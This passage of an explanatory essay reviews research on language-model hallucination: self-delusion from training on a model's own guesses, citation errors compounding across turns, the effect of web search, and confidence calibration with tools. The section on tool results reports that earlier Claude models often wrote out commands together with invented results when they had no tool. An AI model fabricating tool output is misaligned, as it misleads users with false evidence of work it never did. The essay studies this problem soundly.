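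They then trained the model further on games it had played itself, labelled as failures when it had not found the code. The measure fell to 0.177, but the model opened the lock only slightly more often, in 17.1% of games compared with 16.3% before. The extra training had taught the model how often its guesses fail. It couldn't have taught it the last five settings, because the code was different in every game.

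Acting can help even with facts that nobody learns by acting, because feedback can teach a system that it is guessing even if it never supplies the missing facts. But without the failure labels, the model would have trained on its own guesses as though they were an expert's, which is the problem Ortega and colleagues warn about.

Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model or more expert games would not have fixed the problem, since even a perfect predictor of experts would still have it. They suggest that post-training may reduce the same problem in chatbots because it also trains models on their own outputs. This is plausible, but they tested only small models on games. According to the exam account, post-training can also reward lucky guesses, so a model may learn how often it is wrong and still answer.

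### Errors that come back

Douglas and colleagues also describe how the fault might look in a chatbot. A model is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now in its context, where it looks like a statement that Maxwell is the author, and the model continues as if this were established. Parr and Pezzulo's simulated agent made a similar error when it took its own words as observations. The Maxwell example is hypothetical, so evidence from real conversations is needed to show whether chatbots do this.

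In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions to test language models on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite sources for their claims. For every subject except programming, an automatic judge looked up the sources and checked whether they existed and supported the claims.

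Unsupported claims became more common in later turns in these three subjects. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models were building on their own mistakes. In programming, errors became less common, which they attribute to the questions getting narrower as the conversation went on.

The repeated references fit the idea of self-delusion, but most wrong references were not repeated. A model may also repeat a wrong reference because the follow-up question is about the same point and would have led to the same mistake in a fresh conversation. To separate these explanations, researchers could delete the wrong reference from the conversation, or attribute it to the user, and see whether the model still repeats it.

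Reasoning before answering lets a model check its draft without outside evidence. This lowered the average rate of unsupported output from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, but made little difference for DeepSeek's model.

### What search changes

Fan and colleagues ran two of their models with and without web search. The table shows the share of checked claims that the cited source didn't support. For programming, it instead shows the share of replies that used software or functions that don't exist.

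| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But search made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 on law, and Opus did slightly worse on programming with it. The rates without search are high partly because sources are hard to cite from memory, and a true claim counts as unsupported if its reference is wrong.

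Search reduced the two kinds of failure by different amounts. On the questions about research papers, wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The rate of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but said that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

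The model often didn't have the document in front of it, so this isn't necessarily a case of a prior overriding what the document said. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which these models could not open from the search results. They may have seen the title and a short extract and filled in the rest. A citation therefore shows only that a model found a source, not that it read it.

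Other results suggest that search helps most where stored knowledge is weakest. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives three models' scores on one set of factual questions without search and another set with it. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. With search, they scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. The gap between the best and the worst shrank from 46 points to 11. Because the question sets differed, the figures don't measure the effect of search exactly, but the model that scored lowest without search improved the most, as one would expect if search mainly fills in missing facts.

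Models also differ in how well they use the same tool. OpenAI checked replies to ordinary ChatGPT requests with browsing turned on, and found that 4.5% of the factual claims by GPT-5 with reasoning were wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. GPT-5's replies contained 7.2 correct claims on average and o3's contained 7.7, so GPT-5 did not make fewer errors just by saying much less.

More information can also make answers worse. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that forecast events, found that search consistently improved forecasts in economics and sport, but often made no difference or made them worse in politics and in science and technology.

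### Surer and still wrong

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared how search and running code affect a model's stated confidence. They asked a three-billion-parameter model how confident it was in each answer without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning to use the tools. To make the conditions comparable, they looked at confidence on questions the model got wrong in all three.

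On one set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after the training, but the model's average confidence in its wrong answers also rose, from 88% to 95%. On school-level mathematics problems, training the model to run code raised accuracy from 63.4% to 77.0% and lowered its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 89%.

Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each tool gives. Search returns noisy text that may seem to support a wrong answer, while code gives a definite result. This makes sense, because a faulty program may crash or print an impossible number, but a web search rarely returns an explicit statement that the model's answer is wrong. But the comparison also changes the subject from general facts to mathematics, so the tool may not be the only cause. When the model could use code but had not been trained to, its accuracy on the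 mathematics problems fell to 48.6% and its confidence in wrong answers fell to 91%. Some of the lost confidence may therefore have come from trouble with the tool.

In predictive processing terms, the search results lead the model to overestimate its precision. A system that treats every retrieved page as good evidence will become more confident with each one. Xuan and colleagues did not vary the reliability of the pages, so they can't confirm this explanation. They did reduce calibration error by up to 68%, while keeping accuracy competitive, by training search models with a different reward. Each right answer earned at least one point and each wrong answer earned zero or less, with a larger deduction for wrong answers given with more confidence. As in the padlock game, the models learned from outcomes how confident to be in their own answers.

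### Results that no tool returned

A model can't use feedback to correct a guess if it makes up the feedback. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that asked for something the model had no tool to do, such as running code or querying a database. Earlier models often wrote out the command and an invented result. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in only 26.0% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 35.1%. Mythos Preview did so in 84.8%, typically by saying that it lacked the tool and suggesting an alternative. On another 500 prompts that mentioned a missing attachment or left a blank unfilled, it avoided inventing anything 93.8% of the time.

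An invented tool result is more harmful than an ordinary false statement because it looks like real evidence in the context. The model may then base later output on it, and a user who sees what looks like command output has little reason to doubt it. The tool was missing for all three models, so its absence can't explain why the newer model did so much better. Something about that model, most likely its training, let it detect that no result had arrived.

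### Missing facts or corrected predictions

Retrieval seems to help mostly by supplying facts. It reduces invented references because the model can copy a real one, and it helps models with little stored knowledge the most. We would expect both effects without a theory of the brain.

In the padlock game and the training by Xuan and colleagues, feedback made the models more realistic about their own answers but little, if any, more accurate. This is closer to what Pezzulo and colleagues have in mind, since the outcomes exposed wrong predictions and training corrected them. However, ordinary reinforcement learning also explains how a system can learn from its failures. Active inference needs to make a further prediction, such as that a model gains more from choosing its own actions than from seeing the same results passively.

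Researchers could test this with two copies of a model. One would choose its own searches, and the other would receive the same pages in the same order. If both made equally few unsupported claims, the pages alone would account for the benefit. If the copy that chose its searches made fewer, choosing them would have helped beyond supplying the pages. Repeating the comparison during training would test the theory more fairly, because Pezzulo and colleagues claim that acting matters most while a system is learning its model of the world.
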